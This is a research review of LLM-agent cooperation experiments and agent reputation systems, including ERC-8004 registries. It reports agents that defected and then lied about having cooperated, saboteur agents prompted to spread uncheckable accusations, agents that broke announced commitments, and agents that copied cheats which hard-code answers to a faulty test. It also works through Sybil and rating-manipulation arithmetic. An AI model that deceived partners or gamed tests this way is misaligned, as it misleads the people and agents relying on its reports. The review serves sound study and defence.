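Contracts can still leave a generous agent worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged a payoff of 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, though its payoff varied widely between runs. Qwen averaged 1.78 in the same games. The group came close to full cooperation, but payments between agents redistributed much of the benefit.

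CoopEval also assumes that mediators follow their published plans and that contract payments always go through. On an open market, someone would have to see what each agent did and collect the money. Where that is possible, these results favour enforceable payments over records, though records can work without anyone holding power over the agents' money.

### What selection changes

CoopEval also simulates what happens if people abandon agents that earn little. It starts with equal proportions of the six models and repeatedly increases the proportion of those with above-average payoffs, while the models themselves stay the same. Without a mechanism, the achieved share of the gain fell from 7% to 2%, as cooperative agents such as GPT-4o lost out. When the rules made cooperation profitable, the models that failed to cooperate disappeared instead. The achieved share then rose from 59% to 99%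 with repetition, and reached about 100% with mediation and contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation. It requires a payoff for each combination of models, but under reputation an agent's payoff against one partner also depends on how both behaved with everyone else. The low figures for reputation therefore come only from an equal mix that includes the two weakest models. Those figures might improve under selection, as the figures for repetition did, or defection might spread through the records and drive out the cooperative models.

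Selection had the opposite effect when agents could not tell who had cooperated. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as short programs. The models were told to serve the group for half of the programs and to serve themselves for the other half. Each program saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell.

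This agrees with Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory of large anonymous populations. But population size can matter even when agents see every player's contributions, as they did in Huynh and colleagues' game. In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it always earned more than the others in its group. In a population of thirty that formed random groups of six, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk of losing everything was moderate or high. Its groups reached the target more often, and this outweighed earning less than the others in the group.

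## Experiments with planted defectors, false reports and broken promises

None of CoopEval's agents was bound to defect. Researchers have to plant such agents to learn whether a population can cope with them. They have added programs that always defect, told models to sabotage a market, and let agents make promises they are free to break.

### Gossip about a silent defector

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted a single defector among agents that gossip. Their system, ALIGN, uses a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 so that a recipient gains 5. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it then posts a message that everyone can read, in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. With nine agents and 36 rounds, every pair meets once, so no recipient can directly return a donation. Each agent alternates between the two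 roles and is a donor four times.

The instructions tell every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff. Without messages, theory predicts that donors always defect, because future partners never learn how a donor behaved. With messages, full cooperation is also an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/5, since giving up 1 now keeps the next donor willing to give 5. Zhu and colleagues set δ at 0.99 and tested eight models. On average, donors cooperated about 6% of the time without messages and 86% with them.

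Some models responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. When δ was 0.1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never cooperated and o4-mini cooperated 1% of the time, but both cooperated at least 98% of the time when δ was 0.99. GPT-4o mini always cooperated when δ was 0.1, even though cooperating could not be in its interest.

The planted agent always defected and posted nothing. Reasoning models criticised it in 92% of their encounters, and the other agents cooperated with it far less than with one another. Quick exclusion is easy in this game because roles alternate, so the defector can receive at most one gift before its first refusal becomes public. The test would be harder in a large market, where news may not reach every partner, or with a defector that first built a good reputation.

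### Why verdicts worked better than histories

These results look much better than CoopEval's, where access to partners' past actions recovered 23% to 32% of the gain from cooperation. The difference seems to be partly due to how agents interpret what they read. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip with a signal of 0 or 1. In one version the signal had no agreed meaning, and in another all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. The table gives the share of donors that cooperated.

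| Model | No messages | Signal without agreed meaning | Signal with agreed meaning | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 19% | 36% | 69% |
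| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| Average | 6% | 43% | 77% | 86% |

A signal with an agreed meaning carries no more information than a list of past actions, yet it produced most of the improvement, probably because a donor could foresee how others would read its record. CoopEval's agents had to work out for themselves which past defections deserved punishment, without knowing whether others would agree. Gossip added another nine percentage points on average, all from the last four models in the table, whose results varied widely between the five runs.

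Other differences favour ALIGN. Cooperation in its donation game requires a δ of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. ALIGN's prompts remind each donor that the recipient will publish a message for all future agents to see. Its populations were copies of one model, while CoopEval mixed six. When Zhu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma instead, gossip raised average cooperation from 12% to 65%. That is closer to CoopEval's result with the shorter record, which achieved 41% of the gain.

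Zhu and colleagues also built a market of six sellers and six buyers with the payoffs of the product-choice game. Public reviews improved sellers' behavior more than they increased buyers' trust. With reviews, the average share of high-quality goods rose from 20% to 68%. The share of buyers choosing the high-priced product rose from 12% to only 46%, although it is the better choice whenever high quality is at least 50% likely. With Kimi K2, sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time, but buyers still chose the high-priced product only 38% of the time.

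### Selfish and altruistic agents around one lake

Another way to plant untrustworthy agents is to describe some of them as selfish. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this with agents that fish from a shared lake. In each round, the agents decide how hard to fish, may give up some of their own resources to punish another agent, see how well some of the others did, and vote on a rule for the group. Nobody tells them how their catch affects the fish stock. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

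The researchers gave each agent its character in one starting sentence, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist. They compared all-altruistic, all-selfish and mixed populations for seven models, with ten runs of each. When fish regrew slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones, while the smaller models exhausted the lake early whatever their starting sentence. When fish regrew quickly, selfish groups of the smaller models often outlasted altruistic ones, because altruists sometimes fished too little and starved.

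The choice of model mattered much more than the share of altruists. In the fast-growing lake, the model explained 28% of the variation in survival, while the share of altruists explained 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, especially when it started selfish, while Claude and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting sentence.

The group's rules also affected how long groups lasted. For three of the models, the researchers removed voting, the view of others' success, or both. Groups that had neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with an average of 21 across all four versions. Groups that started selfish lasted 38 rounds when they could vote but could not see others' success. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when agents can see one another's results, they may copy whoever is overfishing most profitably at the moment.

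Like RepuNet's self-interested agents, these selfish agents are not bad types, because they can pursue their goal by voting for a catch limit and keeping to it. The experiment therefore shows that groups can govern selfish members, which is easier than coping with members that no rule can influence.

### A market that defectors keep entering

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) used defectors that no rule could influence. In their simulation, eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and need the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. Agents swap goods with their neighbours, and an agent that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Four programs that always defect join the market after 50 rounds, four more after 100, and another eight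 after 150, bringing the total to sixteen, or 47% of the population.

Ng and Shen ran this market under eight sets of rules. The table shows what the average honest agent earned.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no planted defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
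| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under mediation, if both sides hand a swap to the mediator, it goes through as agreed and neither can cheat. Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and honest agents' earnings rose even as defectors arrived. The mediator can guarantee these swaps because it controls the goods, whereas a mediator for data cleaning would first have to judge whether the work was good.

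The reputation score did surprisingly little to protect earnings, which fell by 10% between the first and last 50 rounds, compared with 11% with messages only. Agents in every market already remembered their own partners and could broadcast warnings, so the score may have added little new information. It was also slow to reflect defections. Everyone starts at 1, and each defection multiplies the score by 0.9, so a newly arrived defector looks perfectly reliable and falls below one half only after seven defections.

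Under governance, an automatic regulator flagged agents that defected in more than 40% of their recent trades, cheated the same partner three times in five rounds, or produced or traded too little. It warned them, then fined them, then suspended them for three rounds. Honest agents earned 7% more in total than with messages only, and their earnings were the most equal of any market. But programs that always defect are easy to catch this way. An agent that cheated in a third of its trades and rotated its victims would stay below both limits on cheating.

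With paid sanctions, an agent could spend 1 to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen blame the poor result on free-riding, since each agent would rather let others pay to punish. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have performed about as well as the one with messages only. The market with sanctions earned 41% less before the first planted defector arrived, so something else must have gone wrong. Perhaps the honest agents punished each other wastefully.

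Contracts also did worse than in CoopEval, where they were the most effective mechanism. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared to 12,563 with messages only. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, although each breach cost them 6. Ng and Shen ran each market only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

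### False reports

Defectors that stay silent leave the record accurate, but recipients in ALIGN were free to lie about donors. In theory, they had no incentive to lie or to be honest, because a recipient's future payoff does not depend on what it reports about a donor. Some reports were false. A Gemini agent praised a donor that had given nothing, and a Qwen agent accused a generous donor of defecting and advised everyone to withhold cooperation from it. Average cooperation stayed high despite such messages, but nobody had coordinated them.

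Zhu and colleagues then let donors post their own account of their actions next to the recipient's. Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%. Five models still cooperated at least 71% of the time, but Llama fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi from 73% to 22% and Qwen from 69% to zero. These three often defected and then claimed to have cooperated. One Qwen donor reasoned that its claim would contradict the recipient's report and leave later readers unsure whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues present the test as evidence of robustness, which seems too generous given that an extra opportunity to lie sharply reduced cooperation in three of the eight models.

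Ng and Shen replaced the simple defectors in the mediated market with language-model saboteurs designed to lie and do as much harm as possible. They improved the saboteurs' instructions over six versions. Generic accusations had little effect, because honest agents could check them against a public ledger of trades. The most damaging version cited a real trade and added a claim about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The saboteurs sent 1,099 private messages of this kind and made 766 tempting offers, then defected on them.

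Trades between honest agents fell by 29% in the first 50 rounds of the attack, and honest agents earned 13% less over the whole run than they had with simple defectors. Their earnings never turned negative, and Ng and Shen conclude that the attack weakens the market but does not destroy it. However, the first and crudest saboteurs appeared to raise earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs added useful trade, but each version was run only once, so chance could explain both this gain and the 13% loss. The attack's method is more informative than the size of its effect, because it shows that agents can use a public ledger to refute lies about what an agent did, but not about why it did it.

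### What agents announce and what they do

Agents can also mislead others about their own next move. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models announce a move in six kinds of one-off game and then choose privately. The models chose a different move from the one they had announced in 56.6% of cases. This rate barely changed between group sizes of three and five.

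The figure overstates dishonesty, because the experimenters had assigned the agents' announcements. Some deviations also helped everyone. In the volunteer's dilemma, all players suffer unless one of them makes a sacrifice, so an agent that announced it would not volunteer can help everyone by volunteering anyway when nobody else has offered. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, and an agent can gain from breaking its word only by ordering the expensive dish, which the others help pay for. In their written reasoning, most of the models usually did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise, which is less surprising given that the experimenters had assigned the promises.

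In a companion study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents choose their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Often broken | Rarely broken |
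|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (diner's dilemma) | 15% (weakest link) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% (El Farol bar) | 10% (tragedy of the commons) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% (volunteer's dilemma) | 0% (weakest link) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. In the El Farol game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the agents go, so each has a reason to misstate its plans. Where models broke their word most often, their private plans already contradicted more than 90% of the broken announcements. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where its private plans contradicted only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. It usually seems to have changed its plan after the others made their announcements.

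Experience sometimes made announcements more reliable. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke its word every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second, and between 12% and 28% of the time in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke its word at least 90% of the time in every round. In the volunteer's dilemma, it became less reliable, breaking its word 10% of the time in the first round and more than 30% of the time by the fifth.

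A false announcement does not always mean defection. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, which left each with a payoff of 2. Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each. The two groups would score about equally badly on promises kept, although the Llama agents cooperated in nearly every round. When there are only two possible actions, a listener who knows that an agent's announcements are false 98% of the time can predict its behaviour as well as if they were true 98% of the time.

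When models from different developers meet, they often do not know whether the others consider their announcements binding. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though every agent could see who had kept its word. The theory of reputation for honesty assumes that some agents keep their word whenever they can. None of the three models did so in every game, so a record of kept promises in one kind of deal could be a poor guide to behavior in another.

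High stakes may also change behaviour. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models declared an intended action each turn before choosing their actual one. The two matched about 70% of the time overall, with 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude matched 84% of the time at low stakes. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. The paper describes the early reliability as a deliberate attempt to build trust, but Claude could have produced the same pattern without a plan, by responding to a worsening position. Either way, a good record at low stakes gives an opponent little evidence of how a model will act at high stakes.

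### How one accepted cheat spreads

A planted cheat can also change how the other agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the 17 experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

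Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the increase came from the instructions, which also included a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. This sentence alone led single agents to cheat in 30 of 68 cases. Seeing a cheat had a large separate effect. GPT-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one. The rate rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

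Catching the cheat helped only partly. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that were then shown them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, that the code itself shows them a method that works, or both. The second explanation would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

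Warnings from an honest teammate, who named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, worked well if they came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The others saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, 11% of them cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% cheated, or 12% in networks where the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. The planted cheater may not have caused all of this, because agents that saw only honest teammates fail the test also cheated more often. In networks given a different problem, nobody cheated.

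### Types that depend on company

Most of the models described earlier fix an agent's type before play begins. Vaid's agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating in every condition, but the share that cheated ranged from a few per cent to nearly all, depending on what their teammates had done.

The theory can include agents that are honest until they see a cheat accepted, if a type is any program that turns a history into an action, as in type-based reasoning. But the prior becomes much harder to measure. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would estimate that 7% cheat and would be badly wrong about how many cheat in a team. A long record of honest work is also weaker evidence than it seems if the agent earned it among honest agents. Such an agent resembles a sleeper, although it has no hidden plan and may be unable to predict its own behavior.

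Worst-case guarantees assume a limit on the number of agents that misbehave, but that number can grow after one agent cheats. In the networks without warnings, one planted cheater was followed by about 57 cheats among the 191 other agents. A guarantee that allows for ten Byzantine agents might therefore not hold, even if only one was planted.

This spread of cheating looks like the contagion in Kandori's theory, but it deters nobody, because Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat without retaliating against anyone. The copying is also a problem for reputation systems, which work by showing agents what others have done. A record of a profitable cheat warns agents about it but may also lead them to copy it.

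Cheating a trading partner differs from cheating on a faulty test because the partner suffers a loss. Models also differ in how they respond to cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another team's experiments, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The change in behaviour may also be temporary. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%. Restarting the agent may therefore undo most of the damage, as long as the new one does not read the same record.

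## Reputation scores in deployed agent networks

In most of the experiments above, the researchers controlled who could write to the record. On an open network, anyone can submit a rating. A buyer may find hundreds of ratings for one seller, and some formula has to turn them into a forecast of how the next deal will go.

### From ratings to scores

A plain average is misleading when there are few ratings, because a seller with a single good rating would score 100%. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail corrected this in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). A seller with r good ratings and s bad ones gets a score of

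(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

By Bayes' rule, this score is the probability that the next delivery will be good, if the seller delivers well with a fixed but unknown probability and the buyer initially considers every value of that probability equally likely. With eight good ratings and two bad ones, the score is 9/12, or 75%. With a single good rating and no bad ones it is 67%, and with no ratings it is 50%.

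The formula assumes that each rating honestly reports a separate deal and that the seller's reliability does not change. Jøsang and Ismail relaxed both assumptions by giving less weight to older ratings and to raters with poor scores of their own.

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina built a whole method on weighting raters in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), which they designed for file-sharing networks:

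1. Each agent subtracts its bad deals with a partner from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides these results by their total, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1.
3. Each agent's new score is the sum of the trust that others give it, weighted by their current scores.
4. The algorithm repeats step 3 until the scores stop changing.

At every repetition, a fixed share a of all trust goes to a few agents that the designers trust in advance. In symbols,

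new tᵢ = (1 − a) × Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a × pᵢ,

where cⱼᵢ is the trust that agent j gives to agent i, tⱼ is j's current score, and pᵢ is i's part of the advance trust.

Suppose A and B are honest, and the designers trust only A in advance, with a = 20%. A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to M, a cheat that has served A well a few times. B gives all its trust to A. M also runs a second identity, X, and the two give all their trust to each other.

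| | Start | After one step | After two steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest, trusted in advance) | 100% | 20.0% | 77.6% | 47.2% |
| B (honest) | 0% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 34.0% |
| M (cheat) | 0% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 10.5% |
| X (M's second identity) | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 8.4% |

EigenTrust assumes that agents that provide good service also rate others honestly, and that the agents its designers chose to trust in advance are trustworthy. It also treats a partner that cheated the same as one nobody has met, since both get a score of zero.

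### Fake raters

A Sybil identity is one of many identities that a single party can run and pass off as independent agents. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the problem and argued that such identities are practically always possible unless some authority certifies each agent's identity.

The beta formula alone does not protect against Sybils, which are fake identities controlled by a single party. A cheat with ten bad ratings and no good ones scores 1/12, or 8%. If it adds 90 good ratings from its own Sybils, it scores 91/102, or 89%. Giving less weight to raters with poor scores does not help much, because Sybils can also rate one another.

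EigenTrust does better, because trust can enter a group of Sybils only from outside. M and X together hold 18.9% of all trust in the example, and adding a thousand more identities would not increase the group's share. M still benefits from running X, because it scores 10.5% with X but would score 4.4% if it had no second identity and gave all its trust to A.

Without the advance trust (a = 0), a tenth of the trust passing through A would go to M each time and never return, until M and X held all the trust.

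### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A cheat can also drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Under the beta formula, a seller's score falls from 50% to 33% if it cheats its first buyer, and a new name resets it to 50%. A buyer in the purchase game gains on average by paying whenever the chance of delivery is above one third. A cheat that changes its name after every deal could therefore always find a willing buyer and earn 4 per deal, while honest sellers earn 3.

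*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses reputation when agents can freely change their names. A cheat can return under a new name, so the worst that others can do to it is treat it as a newcomer. If cheating gains an agent 1 immediately, deterring it requires that newcomers earn at least 1/δ less than established agents in the next round, where δ is the discount factor. Honest newcomers bear this loss too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

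In one such arrangement, newcomers must cooperate with established partners that withhold. A newcomer therefore gets 0 instead of 3 in its first deal, which deters cheating if δ is at least 1/3. Friedman and Resnick proved that when new names are free, no other equilibrium does much better than this kind of initial distrust.

An entry fee slightly above 1 would also deter a patient cheat, though it could keep out honest agents that have no money. The other suggestion was a free certified name that each person can obtain only once. The name need not reveal who owns it.

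EigenTrust similarly removes the incentive for whitewashing by giving strangers a score of zero, but this also makes it hard for newcomers to get started. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had agents choose a zero-score partner 10% of the time.

### The ERC-8004 registries

These problems now affect a public system built on ERC-8004, a standard for open registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* (2025), and its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), the standard's authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain registries listed more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

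The standard defines three registries:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The token links to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services.
- **Reputation.** Clients submit a numerical value and up to two tags, such as "uptime", that name what the value measures. They can add a link to a file with details, including proof of payment.
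- **Validation.** Independent validators record whether an agent's work passed a check. They might run the job again, verify a cryptographic proof, or rely on secure hardware that attests which program ran.

The reputation contract stores each rating's value and tags, and whether the client has withdrawn it. It records the link to the detailed file only in the blockchain's event log, which other contracts cannot read. A withdrawn rating remains visible. An agent therefore cannot erase its record, unlike the agents in Pei's theory, but it can abandon its whole identity.

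The first draft of *ERC-8004* kept ratings off the blockchain. In a forum discussion, one contributor explained that nobody would rely on a single rating, and that users would combine ratings and weight the reviewers themselves. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, put scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer. This would have made it harder for strangers to smear an agent, but an agent could still have authorised its own Sybils. Ethereum acknowledged that the requirement only partly reduced spam.

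The live contracts let any account rate any agent without permission, except that an agent's registered owner and operators cannot rate it. Ratings do not have to use a 0–100 scale.

### Most registrations offer no service

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the contracts' deployment until 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and gathered data on fees and x402 payments. The validation registry was not yet in use on any of these blockchains, and Base's documentation page, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, lists only the identity and reputation registries.

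| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
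| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that keep any unflagged rating | 84% | 22% | 13% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid registration file that declared a service. This count includes any declared service, whether or not it works, although the study's abstract calls these services "live". Many other registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file, and nearly half of all registrations were made in batches. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but more than half of all agents there shared the same description of a trading agent.

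A placeholder can be legitimate. Some platforms register names in bulk and pass them on to their users, and an owner may reserve a name before the agent is ready. But the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents a buyer could hire.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. They found that the registries met none of them.

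Ratings are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these were tagged "revenues". Selecting ratings by tag does not solve the problem, because some reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and others used it for marks out of 100. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on the two blockchains were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

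A small number of false ratings must not be able to move the score arbitrarily. The contract's summary function returns a plain average, and a single value can be as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. To move an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker needs one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

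Even if the contract capped ratings at 100, an attacker could raise the average of n ratings from m to τ by adding at least n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one added rating.

Each rating must also come from a real deal. At least 98.7% of ratings on every blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that x402 payments use. Some of the others may have paid from another account or dealt with the agent outside the blockchain, but a buyer that reads the record cannot tell them from people who never used the service. Commenters on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* similarly say that public feedback may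 show only part of what agents do.

Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn. On Base, a rating costs a median of $0.0027 in network fees. Among agents whose x402 payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. Past payments are only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain from a false score, but a seller would need to earn very little from a better score to recover the cost of a fake rating.

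### Finding Sybils by their funding

A new blockchain account needs some of the local currency to pay fees, so somebody has to fund it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back to its source and flagged reviewers that shared a source, including reviewers on different blockchains. They did not count smart contracts as sources, because a contract may serve many unrelated users.

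Removing all ratings from flagged reviewers left about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents with at least one rating. Those 6,000 are about 3.5% of all registered agents.

Independent reviewers can share a funding source, since an exchange may pay many customers' withdrawals from one ordinary account, and a company may fund accounts for its users. Xiong and colleagues do not report excluding exchanges, and they give no estimate of how often the method flags independent reviewers. The method can also miss Sybils if their operator funds each one from a different source or through a smart contract.

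The behaviour of the largest groups supports the researchers' conclusion. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions. The funding rule alone would not have connected these accounts, because a contract funded them.

On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote about three quarters of all ratings. They rated only 312 agents and gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases. These ratings were clearly not independent, but they may not have been advertising. Among agents on that chain with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically lowered an agent's score by nine points. An automated testing service could produce this pattern. On Ethereum, flagged ratings typically raised the scores of agents with both kinds of ratings by eleven points, and by sixteen if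 the agent had a declared service.

Ratings with proof of payment are harder to interpret. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means little, because reviewers can enter anything. But of the 770 ratings with a claimed proof, 669 contained a payment code that matched a real transfer, nearly always into the same escrow service. At least 612 of the flagged ratings therefore referred to a real payment. Either some operators were paying for deals with themselves, or the method flagged real customers whose accounts had a common funder. We cannot tell which from the payment data, because the escrow pools everyone's money.

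### What a name refers to

Even honest ratings can mislead if someone else now controls the identity. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and when its owner sells it, the contract clears the agent's payment address but keeps its ratings.

Steven Tadelis studied the sale of names in *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (1999). In his model, sellers are either good or bad, and customers cannot see when a name changes hands. He showed that sellers trade names in every equilibrium, and that no equilibrium has only good sellers buying good names. The purchase game suggests why bad sellers want good names. An untrusted cheat earns 1 per deal, but with a trusted name it can earn 4 once, so it would pay up to 3 for a name that it intends to ruin.

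The trade in names also has a benefit, which Tadelis examined in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002). A seller would normally cheat in its last deal before leaving the market. But if it can sell its name, and a clean record raises the price by more than the 1 it could gain by cheating, it earns more by delivering.

Unlike in Tadelis's model, everyone can see when an ERC-8004 token moves to a new account. A buyer could give less weight to ratings from before a transfer, but this would also penalise harmless transfers. For example, one account on Base transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to other addresses, apparently as part of a platform's registration process. An owner can also avoid a visible transfer by handing over the account's private key.

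The owner can also change the agent without selling it. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model, although agents with different models can behave very differently. The same applies to the agent's instructions and tools. If many agents run on one model, an update to that model can make all their records out of date at once.

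Suppose an agent has 100 good ratings, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that delivers only two of the next ten orders. The beta score is still 103/112, or 92%. If each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the score falls to about 48%. But this fading also makes bad records disappear sooner, and an honest agent must keep trading to maintain its score.

Hidden replacement can also be useful. In Samuelson's model, a competent firm keeps making an effort because customers can never be sure that it is still the same firm. This works only if customers notice when quality falls, which they cannot do if most ratings are false.

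Current proposals for agent identifiers try to tie a name to something harder to replace. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft that no standards body has endorsed, sorts agents into three levels. Agents at the top level have passed a cryptographic check, for example by proving control of an internet domain. Those in the middle only state which organisation they belong to, and those at the bottom are experimental. Each agent also has a score between 0 and 1, which the issuer signs and dates.

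Hood leaves the calculation of scores to competing providers and compares these providers to credit bureaus. The signature shows who issued a score, and the date lets a buyer reject an old one. But last week's score may already be wrong if the operator changed the model yesterday. A domain name costs far more than a fake rating, but at only a few dollars a year it would not stop a cheat that expects to earn more from each name.

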